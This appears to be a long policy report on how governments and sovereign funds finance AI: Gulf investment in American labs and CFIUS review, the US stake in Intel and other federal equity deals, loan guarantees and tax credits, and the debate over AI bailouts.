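President Trump called for faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries in February 2025. The resulting Known Investor Program is still a pilot. CFIUS has asked a sample of its most frequent filers to complete a long questionnaire, so that it already knows them when they file a deal. CFIUS says the programme will not change which deals it can review or the legal process for reviewing them. A Treasury official expects to introduce the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

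The Treasury has proposed strict conditions for investors to qualify for the fast track, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). Applicants would have to disclose their ties to adversary countries through investment partners, business exposure, foreign government subsidies or contracts, and suppliers of hardware and software (Milbank, 2026). Abu Dhabi's funds might struggle with some of these requirements, since Mubadala still invests in China and plans to invest more. CFIUS has not named the investors in the pilot.

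CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* warns that investment from friendly countries can hide other owners. CFIUS once flagged a German company's plan to buy another German company because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer and the target had operations in the United States. MGX's fund has outside investors from several continents, so an official could know MGX well without knowing everything about who provides the fund's money.

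Fast-track review matters more to Abu Dhabi for data centres than for labs, because small, passive stakes in labs need no review. Buying a data-centre company such as Aligned, or a large share in one, can give the buyer control, so the deal may need a review, and a delay in that review can hold up construction.

### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic's managers have discussed the risks of state shareholders more openly than most, though not always intentionally. When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the lab would not accept Saudi money, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. Yet a Mubadala company became the largest buyer in the same sale. Semafor says Anthropic at first ruled out money from the region, but in that sale, at least, its refusal did not extend to the UAE.

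In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He accepted that taking the money would probably enrich "dictators", but thought that a rule against ever letting bad people profit from Anthropic would be "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

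His main reason was that he thought the Middle East had $100bn or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Anthropic had wanted a rule to keep large AI data centres out of the Gulf, so that no lab could gain by moving closer to its governments. Washington had not imposed one, and he argued that a lab that held back alone would be at a disadvantage to rivals that took the money.

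Amodei was willing for Anthropic to take purely financial investment, but he still thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments parts of the AI supply chain, such as large training sites. He wrote that investors expected to join later rounds would have some soft power and could make it harder to refuse other requests. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse them if they came.

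The memo drew criticism for hypocrisy, as Amodei had expected. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared it with his earlier argument that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with the company's founding promise to put safety first.

One reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that a company can consistently want a rule for everyone and decline to follow it alone, just as someone can support higher taxes without sending the government a donation. But any lab could use this argument to justify copying almost anything its rivals do, including building in the Gulf. So the argument depends heavily on the limit Amodei set, and on whether Anthropic keeps to it.

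He had conceded the other complaint, that the shares would make authoritarian rulers richer. MGX's unrealised gain on Anthropic has since made that complaint more concrete.

Qatar's sovereign fund bought its first shares in Anthropic two months after the memo and was still buying in May 2026, according to Darasha, in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Amodei had worried about this kind of repeat investment. Anthropic is not among the eight American firms that BIS cleared to bring chips into the UAE, which is consistent with his limit on hosting but could have other explanations.

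### What researchers have found about sovereign funds

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, reports the best-known finding on what happens to a company when a sovereign wealth fund buys its shares. It compares 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial institutions. For each purchase, it measures the abnormal return around the announcement, which is the rise in the share price beyond what movements in the wider market would explain.

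Share prices rose when sovereign funds bought shares, but by about 2.67 percentage points less than when comparable private investors did. For a company worth $10bn, the difference is about $267m. A later survey of the field, *A Financial Force to be Reckoned With?* (Fotak, Gao and Megginson, 2016), gives rises of 1–3% for sovereign purchases and about 5% for private ones.

Bortolotti and colleagues found that sovereign funds' choice of companies did not explain the discount. The published version of their paper also reported that the companies' return on assets and sales growth fell over the three years after the investment. An earlier version had found no long-term difference in share prices. Both findings can be true if investors foresaw the weaker results and marked the shares down at the start.

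The discount was larger where funds took board seats. The University at Buffalo (2015), where Fotak taught, reported that returns were worst for funds open to heavy government interference, especially when they bought large or controlling stakes and joined the board. Most of these funds belonged to undemocratic governments.

*Taming Leviathan* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, 2019), a follow-up that is closer to MGX's case, found that funds from autocracies can reduce the discount by investing passively, which means buying small stakes, investing through subsidiaries and not seeking control. Funds from democracies reduce it by being active. Companies' later operating results follow the same pattern. Yet funds from autocracies choose to be passive less often than other funds. MGX fits the kind of autocratic investor that does least harm, since it is a subsidiary-like vehicle with small stakes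 and no reported board seat in a lab.

Even so, the numbers apply only loosely to AI labs. The sample consists of listed companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private when MGX invested, so there was no public share price to measure. MGX bought more Anthropic shares at the listing, but so many others invested at the same time that nobody could isolate its effect. The sample also ends in 2012, long before a sovereign fund could invest in anything like a frontier lab.

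The research also covers only part of what people ask about the labs. A lower share price shows that investors expect a sovereign owner to be worse for profits, through political interference or less careful monitoring of managers, but not that any interference took place. A fund could also push a lab towards decisions that raise profits but harm other people, such as selling to a government that spies on its citizens, and this would not produce a discount.

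### Tracing a decision to an investor

Lattanzio and Megginson reason that if governments use their funds for political ends, relations between two countries should affect both where the funds invest and how closely foreign regulators examine them. The UAE's investments in American AI grew as it became closer to Washington, which seems to fit this prediction. But American AI was also booming, and private funds with no foreign policy goals bought the same shares in the same rounds.

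It is even harder to show that an investor changed what a lab did. The most obvious possible example is OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi, because MGX was already a partner in the American Stargate project when OpenAI announced the cluster. However, the UAE also offered land, power and customers, and the US government backed the Abu Dhabi project. Anthropic has taken money from MGX several times without announcing a similar site in the UAE. The two companies differ in many other respects, but an MGX shareholding was evidently not enough to bring Anthropic to Abu Dhabi.

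Anthropic's decision to seek Gulf money is easier to trace, because Amodei explained it in a memo. The lab changed its policy because it wanted state capital, and he mentioned no demand from an investor.

Some influence is open and welcome, such as the introductions and help with expansion abroad that Singapore's GIC says it gave Anthropic. This kind of help can affect which markets a lab enters first, even if the investor asks for nothing.

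A change in Anthropic's support for strict chip controls would be more revealing, since the UAE has lobbied against them. If Anthropic softened its position on chips for the Gulf, its Emirati shareholders would be one possible explanation, along with its need for computing capacity and for good relations with Washington. Outsiders would need evidence such as a dated request from an investor to tell whether the shareholders were the reason. As a listed company, Anthropic has to announce new directors and important contracts, but it does not have to publish conversations with shareholders, and the memo on Gulf money became public only because someone leaked it. OpenAI, which is still private, discloses less.

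## How the US government became a shareholder

The US government acquired its largest shareholding, 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, by attaching new terms to grants it had already awarded, whereas the Gulf funds bought their shares in American labs with cash. The government has since announced dozens of other stakes. No court has yet ruled on whether the Intel deal was legal.

### From grant to shares at Intel

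Intel was once the world's largest chip manufacturer, but it largely missed the AI boom and needed a lot of money for its plan to make chips for other companies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered grants and loan guarantees for chip factories. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give Intel up to $7.865bn, in instalments, as it reached milestones at plants in four states. Intel had also won about $3.2bn under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. By mid-2025 it had received $2.2bn and had requested another $850m that it had earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). Richard Paisner is an Intel shareholder who is suing to undo the deal that later gave the government a stake in the company.

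President Trump disliked the CHIPS Act, and his administration held back the rest of the money. On 7 August 2025 he demanded that Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump says he suggested there that the United States should get 10% of Intel, and that Tan said he would consider it.

On 18 August, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's finance chief. He warned the company against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel records cited in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which is based on newly unsealed court papers. He said the board could refuse, but that he could not predict the consequences. The directors approved the deal four days later.

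Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a filing for investors, sets out how the conversion worked:

1. Commerce agreed to release the remaining $5.695bn of the main grant at once. In return Intel issued it 274.6m new shares, at $20.74 each.
2. Intel put another 158.7m shares into escrow, an account that holds them until Commerce has paid for them. Commerce receives one share for every $20 of Secure Enclave money that it pays Intel.
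3. Intel also gave Commerce a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a fixed price.
4. Commerce agreed to cancel most of Intel's obligations under the main grant.

The government thus got 433.3m shares for $8.87bn, an average of $20.47 each. Trump put their market value at about $11bn, which implies a discount of roughly $2bn. He also boasted that he had paid "ZERO", which is true in the sense that Intel received no more money than the previous administration had promised.

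Intel did get the money faster and with fewer conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions that Commerce dropped, including project milestones and a requirement to share some of the cash from each project with the government if the project did well. Washington therefore gave up a claim on the profits of particular factories in return for a share of the whole company. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks.

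The government has not yet received all its Intel shares. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel released only about 24m from escrow in the nine months to late September 2026. With the shares it received at closing, the government has about 300m, or roughly 7% of the company, plus any that Intel released in late 2025. If Intel stops being eligible for Secure Enclave payments while shares are still in escrow, the Commerce Department gets half of those shares for free and Intel cancels the rest.

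Commerce has no board seat and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where a vote would harm the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government. This keeps the government from using its votes to direct Intel, but it also protects the directors, because a block of up to 9.9% will nearly always support them against other shareholders. Paisner argues that the directors gave themselves a personal benefit when they approved this arrangement.

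### What the stake is worth

The table shows the value of all 433.3m shares, including those in escrow.

| Date | Value |
|---|---|
| August 2025, at the agreed price | $8.9bn |
| 24 April 2026 | About $36bn |
| 30 June 2026 | $61.7bn |
| Late October 2026 | About $41bn |
| 1 December 2026 | $27.1bn |

Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) linked the April rise to a better sales forecast. The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried, and the June and December figures come from the Los Angeles Times. In December the stake was still worth three times what the government paid for it, but it had lost 56% of its value in five months.

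The US government could not have sold at the peak, because the agreement barred any sale until late August 2026, a year after the deal closed. Since then the Commerce Department has been able to sell only through large public offerings, and it cannot sell shares still in escrow. The roughly 300m shares it owned outright were worth about $19bn at the December price.

Officials offered to help Intel find customers, which it needs if it is to make other firms' chips. According to Intel's notes of the August call, which WIRED obtained, the board should consider what a friendly administration could do for the company, "including with customers" (Attack of the Fanboy, *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*). The notes are evidence of an offer, but they do not show that an official later found Intel a customer. If officials did approach American chip designers, the designers would have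 had good reason to listen, because the Commerce Department also decides where they may export their products.

### The rest of the portfolio

Between Trump's return to office and late October 2026, the government announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, together worth about $30bn. Intel accounts for nearly a third of the money. The total is less than the figure Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives for the cost of one gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Most of it went to companies that supply the AI industry with materials and parts, or to fields that have little to do with AI.

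| Sector | Deals by late October 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 14 | Intel; xLight, which makes lasers for chip production ($150m) |
| Metals, minerals and other resources | At least 16 | MP Materials, a rare-earth miner (15%); Korea Zinc ($2.15bn, with private investors) |
| Quantum computing | 9 companies | IBM ($1bn) |
| Energy | Not counted separately | Westinghouse, a builder of nuclear reactors (an option on 20%) |

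The sectors overlap. The Wall Street Journal counted Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems as chip companies, though both are trying to build fusion power plants. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* links the nuclear deal to AI's demand for electricity. Abu Dhabi's state fund ADQ has put money into some of the minerals deals as a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*.

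Two think tanks keep the most cited counts of the government's stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations counts deals, and its *Washington's Growing Portfolio* explains that the tracker includes "quasi-equity", such as warrants, and investments by the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government bank that mainly invests abroad. The Cato Institute counts each company once and leaves out DFC investments. It also leaves out Alcoa, because the Pentagon invested in a gallium project at one of the company's refineries and not in Alcoa itself.

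Cato's total of 41 is therefore close to the Council's 43 largely by coincidence. CBS News also gave 41 as the number of companies in which the government "holds" stakes, but that word is too strong, because Cato found that 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced, 15 had closed and four had closed in part. Most of the quantum deals had not closed by late October.

### Warrants and the golden share

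A warrant costs the government little or nothing at first and pays off if the share price rises above the price fixed in the warrant. The Pentagon can buy 3.75% of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, at one cent a share over ten years, which is nearly the same as owning the shares. The government has a five-year option on Westinghouse that includes the power to make the company list on the stock market if its value passes $30bn.

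Intel's warrant works more like a penalty. It lets Commerce buy up to 240.5m shares at $20, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% before late August 2030. If Intel sold control of that business while its shares stood at $62.54, their price on 1 December, Commerce could pay $4.8bn for shares worth $15bn. The $10.2bn gain would come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who would probably object to the sale for that reason.

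The US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets it veto major business decisions, which gives it more formal say over U.S. Steel than over Intel, where it owns shares worth billions.

### Which laws allow it

At least four agencies hold the stakes, but only the DFC has clear legal authority to own shares, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). Congress gave the DFC that power in 2018 for development projects abroad, and has since broadened it and raised the DFC's investment ceiling from $60bn to $205bn.

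The Commerce Department relies on the CHIPS Act, which lets it enter into "transactions as may be necessary". Paisner replies that Congress set up a programme of grants and loan guarantees, that the Act does not mention taking shares, and that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a listed company. The DFC's 2018 law supports his argument because it suggests that Congress explicitly grants the power to take shares when it means to. The original grant supports the department's position because it already entitled the department to part of the cash from Intel's projects, which is not so far from ownership.

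In March 2026, Paisner filed a derivative suit, a shareholder's suit on Intel's behalf, asking Delaware's Court of Chancery to cancel the shares. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that some negotiation took place and that the company got its money immediately.

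Paisner also says that Intel received nothing of value, because the government paid only what it already owed. This argument seems weaker than his one about legal authority. In December 2024 Intel's finance chief said the company was about a third of the way through the milestones, so much of the money still depended on future work. Yet Intel certified at the closing that it had spent at least $7.865bn on eligible costs, as much as the entire grant, which suggests it might have collected most of the money anyway.

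Intel warned investors in August 2025 that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised and void. A judge who cancelled the shares would have to decide what happens to the $5.7bn that Intel received for them. Such a ruling might also cast doubt on Commerce's other stakes, which made up more than half of all the deals in mid-2026, if they rest on the same clause. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, a former assistant secretary of defence welcomed the suit, saying that shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do.

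The Pentagon's authority to buy shares is also uncertain. Its Office of Strategic Capital, set up in 2022 to draw private money into critical technologies, can make loans. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026), citing one unnamed person, reports that Congress had already signalled that the office had no power to buy shares when it declined to pass proposals to grant it. This is suggestive at most, because Congress leaves proposals out of bills for many reasons.

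### Section 1051

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a defence bill for fiscal 2027 whose section 1051 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital explicit authority to buy shares until 2037. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $250m for the first year, only for critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, and that Congress would still have to fund this separately. Section 1051 would not cover AI labs, chipmakers or quantum companies, or the Commerce Department's stake in Intel.

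Bloomberg Government described the provision as a limit on the Pentagon, while the Cato Institute called it a reward for deals of doubtful legality. Both descriptions make sense, because the Pentagon has already bought shares without clear permission. Committee staff defended the plan as a "very robust reporting regime and ethics regime", according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Section 1053 of the bill would require the Pentagon to give the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past investments within 30 days. Cato supports that requirement but wants section 1051 removed.

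Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment to bar the office from buying into companies in which senior officials hold significant interests. In November a coalition of advocacy groups asked both armed services committees to drop the authority altogether in a letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026).

Congress had not passed the bill by early December, when twelve senators were urging congressional leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the provision will lapse and Democrats will control the next version. They have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's investments, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National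 Security Outlook* (2026).

### Supply, profit and favouritism

Defenders of the stakes point first to America's dependence on foreign suppliers. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and China supplies 72% of America's imported rare earths, which are used in nearly every defence system. CSIS argues that private American companies cannot easily compete in these industries with foreign rivals whose governments will absorb losses. It also considers Intel the only company headquartered in America that can make advanced chips.

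That is a good argument for public money, but less obviously one for taking shares. The Pentagon owns 15% of MP Materials and has also promised to buy all its magnets for ten years, above a minimum price. The purchase promise, rather than the stake, guarantees a market for the magnets. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, recommends long-term contracts like this instead of stakes. When Commerce took its shares in Intel, it dropped the milestones that had tied its money to particular factories. The deal may still have helped supply by getting cash to a struggling company quickly, and the warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories.

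The financial argument is stronger. If the government is going to pay for a factory anyway, taxpayers may as well own something afterwards. A grant to Intel would have given them a share of project profits above a threshold, whereas the Intel shares have tripled in value. But nearly all of the portfolio's known gain comes from Intel, and other shareholders paid for part of it through dilution. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as spending and provide little means of recording what the shares earn, so the gain appears in no budget document.

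Holtz-Eakin objected that government stakes could lead to favouritism, asking who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. Even the Senate committee that wrote section 1051 acknowledged a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" when explaining why officials need clearer ethics rules. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, while the government also owned shares. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House again points to the trust that his children manage.

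Officials can favour a company without the government owning any of it. The US government had no stake in Nvidia in November 2026, when the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after forcing him out. The board said that input from senior US officials had reassured it about national security. A shareholding gives officials a financial reason to intervene as well, and lets them cite any profit afterwards.

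The objection that nobody is in charge is easier to establish. Jonathan Hillman, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, told the Wall Street Journal that the portfolio has many dealmakers and "no chief investment officer". The government publishes no single list of what it owns, and the unlisted companies in the portfolio, such as xLight, file no public accounts. Without a manager for the whole portfolio, each agency has to decide for itself when to sell and whether to vote its shares.

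### The stakes of 2008 to 2013

The US government had last owned shares on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis, when it rescued banks, the insurer AIG and carmakers. In October 2008 Congress authorised the $700bn Troubled Asset Relief Program and created a special inspector general, who reported every quarter, and an oversight panel. Government auditors also checked the programme regularly. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what companies did with the money. The government's current shareholdings have no equivalent oversight.

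The rescues had mixed financial results. CSIS cites the carmakers as a good return, but the Treasury recovered roughly $10bn less from General Motors than it had put in, a loss it accepted to prevent a collapse. The current stakes face a stricter financial test if their defenders count profit as a benefit.

The Treasury bought shares in failing companies and wanted to sell them once the companies recovered. It sold its last General Motors shares in December 2013. The newer stakes are meant to reduce reliance on Taiwanese chips and Chinese minerals, a problem with no comparable end point. Kevin Hassett, then Trump's chief economic adviser, called the Intel deal "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". The published terms specify when Commerce may begin selling its Intel shares but set no deadline for doing so.

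## Loans, guarantees and the question of a rescue

A government can also help to pay for AI without owning any of it, by guaranteeing loans, reducing taxes, leasing out land or buying services. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. These attract less notice than a purchase of shares, partly because some of them cost the government nothing unless a project fails.

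### A guarantee on a $10 billion loan

Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Suppose a little-known builder wants to borrow $10bn for a data centre and repay it all after ten years. The figures here are illustrative:

- Lenders could earn 5% a year with almost no risk by lending to the US government instead.
- They see a 4% chance each year that the builder will fail. If it does, they expect the site and its ageing chips to sell for half the debt. Their average loss is 4% of $5bn, or $200m a year, which is 2% of the loan.
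- They want another 1% for the discomfort of a possible $5bn loss.

So the lenders charge 8%, a plausible rate for a weak borrower. Even the bonds for Meta's $27bn Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which had Meta behind it, yielded 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

| | No guarantee | Guarantee on 80% | Full guarantee |
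|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 8% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Interest per year | $800m | $560m | $500m |
| Lenders' loss if the builder fails | $5bn | $1bn | None |
| Taxpayers' loss if the builder fails | None | $4bn | $5bn |

A full guarantee saves the builder $300m a year but does not make the project less likely to fail. If the builder fails, the government pays the lenders $10bn, takes over the site and sells it for $5bn. On these assumptions, the chance of this happening within the ten years is about one in three.

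The government could charge the builder a fee of $200m a year to cover its average loss, and the builder would still save $100m. Economists disagree about whether that $100m is a real saving. Some argue that a government can spread a $5bn loss over the whole population, so it need not charge extra for bearing the risk. Others argue that an AI crash would probably come with a recession, when tax revenue is already falling, so taxpayers deserve the extra 1% as much as a bank does. Federal budget rules follow the first view and count only the average loss, so a guarantee looks cheaper in the budget than it would be from any private insurer.

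The guarantor also gets little if things go well. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535m loan to the solar panel maker Solyndra and lost nearly all of it when the company went bankrupt in 2011. In 2010 it lent $465m to Tesla, which repaid the money early. The department's warrants to buy Tesla shares lapsed as a result, so it earned interest but gained nothing when the share price later rose.

### Tax credits, land and promises to buy

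A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a dollar for each dollar of credit. Companies that build chip factories in the United States can claim 35% of the cost of their buildings and equipment, and they get the difference in cash if they owe less tax than that. If Congress extended this credit to AI data centres, the owner of a one-gigawatt site would get about $16bn, based on Bernstein's figure of $47bn for the cost of the site. The Treasury would pay that whether or not the site had enough tenants, but it would owe nothing more if the owner failed.

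Data-centre owners already get a smaller benefit. Since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the full price of equipment such as servers from their taxable profits in the first year. For the $32bn of servers in a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, this brings forward about $6.7bn of tax relief at the 21% corporate rate. The Treasury collects more tax in later years, so the deduction works like an interest-free loan.

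Cheap federal land saves a builder more time than money, because land is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. These are old nuclear sites with heavy power lines nearby, and builders there deal with only one landlord, the federal government.

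A government can also promise to buy computing time. If it agrees to spend $1bn a year for ten years, the builder can borrow against that contract, much as the developers at Abilene borrowed against Oracle's lease. The public gets computing time it can use, but newer chips may make the same computing much cheaper by the fifth year, while the government goes on paying the old price.

Federal lending already supports AI's electricity supply. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1bn to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years.

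### The word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She said a federal guarantee, or "backstop", would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company borrow more against the same amount of its own money. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

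David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, answered the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had really been asking for a bailout.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. He thought governments might want to build their own computing reserves, and that cheaper capital could make sense for those.

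OpenAI had, however, asked for a different kind of public money. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, it proposed extending the 35% tax credit to AI data centres, AI server makers and grid equipment suppliers. It also suggested grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees for data centres. But the credit would be worth up to $3.5bn upfront on a $10bn data centre, more than the $3bn of interest that the full guarantee in the example saves over ten years.

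Sacks's argument about five companies is convincing if one lab fails through its own mistakes, but less so if they all run short of money together. That could easily happen, because they depend on many of the same investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers. Later that month Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and that the country could not afford to go backwards.

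### Guarantees that nobody has promised

If remarks like that one lead lenders to expect a government rescue, they may charge the borrower less interest even though no official has promised anything. This is called an implicit guarantee. In the example above, lenders who saw a 50% chance of a full rescue would need only half the extra interest, so they would charge 6.5% instead of 8%. The builder would save $150m a year. The government would collect no fee for the guarantee, and its budget would show no cost.

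The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed in this way for decades. Their bonds carried a notice that the government did not guarantee them, but lenders expected a rescue anyway, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the companies paid about 0.4 percentage points less interest than comparable firms. The rescue came in 2008, when the government took over both companies.

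In November 2009 Dubai World, a holding company owned by Dubai's government, asked for more time to repay roughly $26bn. Many lenders had assumed that the government would back the company's debt, but Dubai's finance department said it had never guaranteed it. Abu Dhabi then provided $10bn, which repaid one maturing bond in full, but the banks waited years for their money. Anyone who lends to G42 for the Abu Dhabi campus must similarly guess how much support the emirate would provide.

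It is unclear whether American AI companies already have an implicit government guarantee. Some people saw one in President Trump's campaign to get Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia in November 2026. The company regained $952bn of market value in a day, and Common Dreams (2026) cites an Axios reporter who called the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry". But no public money changed hands, and Nvidia was not short of cash. The episode is decent evidence that Trump will act when AI shares fall sharply, but much weaker evidence that he would repay a bank that had lent to a failed data-centre builder.

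Lichtenberg reports a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds, the extra interest investors demand over safer debt, have widened. This suggests that investors are not sure of a government rescue, since they would not demand more interest if they were. They may still expect a partial rescue, which can't be ruled out because nobody can observe how wide the spreads would be without that expectation.

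### What the industry owes

American companies had issued more than $680bn of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of 2026 borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) reports these Federal Reserve figures.

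The larger sums do not yet count as debt, because under American accounting rules a big technology company does not record a data centre lease on its balance sheet until the building is ready for use. As at Abilene, developers borrow against the company's long lease. *Will the US’s gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (The Irish Times, 2026) likens this to the financing of many Irish apartment schemes. The company may also sign a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, or a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the site later sells for less than an agreed amount. These private commitments work like a government guarantee, because a strong company's credit lets a weaker one borrow cheaply.

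Two central banks added up such promises in November 2026.

| Who counted | Companies | Off-balance-sheet commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | More than $3tn |
| ECB | The same seven and Anthropic | More than $4tn |

Anthropic's $900.9bn of commitments could explain much of the gap, though the methods also differ. Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* gives a more exact figure for the ECB's total and reports that it rose 287% in a year, which implies an earlier total of about $1.2tn.

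Neither total is a forecast of losses. The sums are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as one due next year, and the companies will get computing capacity for most of what they pay. Some money is probably counted twice. If Anthropic promises to rent capacity from a cloud company that has leased the building from a developer, the ECB's count includes both promises, although the same customers' money will pay for them.

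Even so, the growth worries the ECB. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), six of its economists list similarities to the years before 2008, including loans that outlast the equipment they paid for and debt building up outside the banks. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that euro-area banks have no large direct exposure to AI assets but could lose money through their links with funds and insurers.

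If a lab stopped paying, its cloud provider would normally absorb the loss first, because the provider would still owe rent on the building. The developer's lenders would lose money only if the provider failed too, or had promised less than the lenders thought. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier slices of that debt. The largest American banks have close to $1tn of exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities. According to TNOnline's *Fed*, Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, says the debt behind the boom is still limited, so he worries less about direct losses than about hedge funds having to sell quickly in a falling market. On that view, the first institution to ask for a rescue could easily be a lender that few people associate with AI.

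### The resolutions against a bailout

On 29 October 2026 the House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 colleagues, introduced a resolution against rescues. They call on Congress to refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or financial institutions facing collapse because of AI, and instead to help the workers and savers harmed, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. They also want to rule out emergency lending, injections of capital and golden parachutes for executives, according to Townhall (2026).

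In the Senate, Adam Schiff of California planned to introduce a similar resolution after the Thanksgiving recess. He had argued in the Wall Street Journal that no AI company should be too big to fail.

Neither resolution would be binding if passed. Casar wants a House vote early in the next Congress, when Democrats will have the majority, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The vote would put members on record, but it would not change the law that lets the Federal Reserve lend in an emergency. Since 2010 the Fed has had to offer such loans to a broad group of borrowers and get the Treasury's approval, so it could not rescue a single lab, but it could still support the whole market for data-centre bonds. Bernie Sanders's bill for a public stake in the labs includes a ban on bailouts that would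 be legally binding.

Even a law against rescues might not convince lenders that Congress would refuse one. Before a crisis, Congress does best to rule out rescues, because lenders then take more care. Once a crisis arrives, a rescue may be cheaper than the damage, and Congress can repeal the law. In 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, then passed it four days later, after share prices had plunged. A resolution against rescues makes such a reversal more embarrassing, which may discourage some lending.

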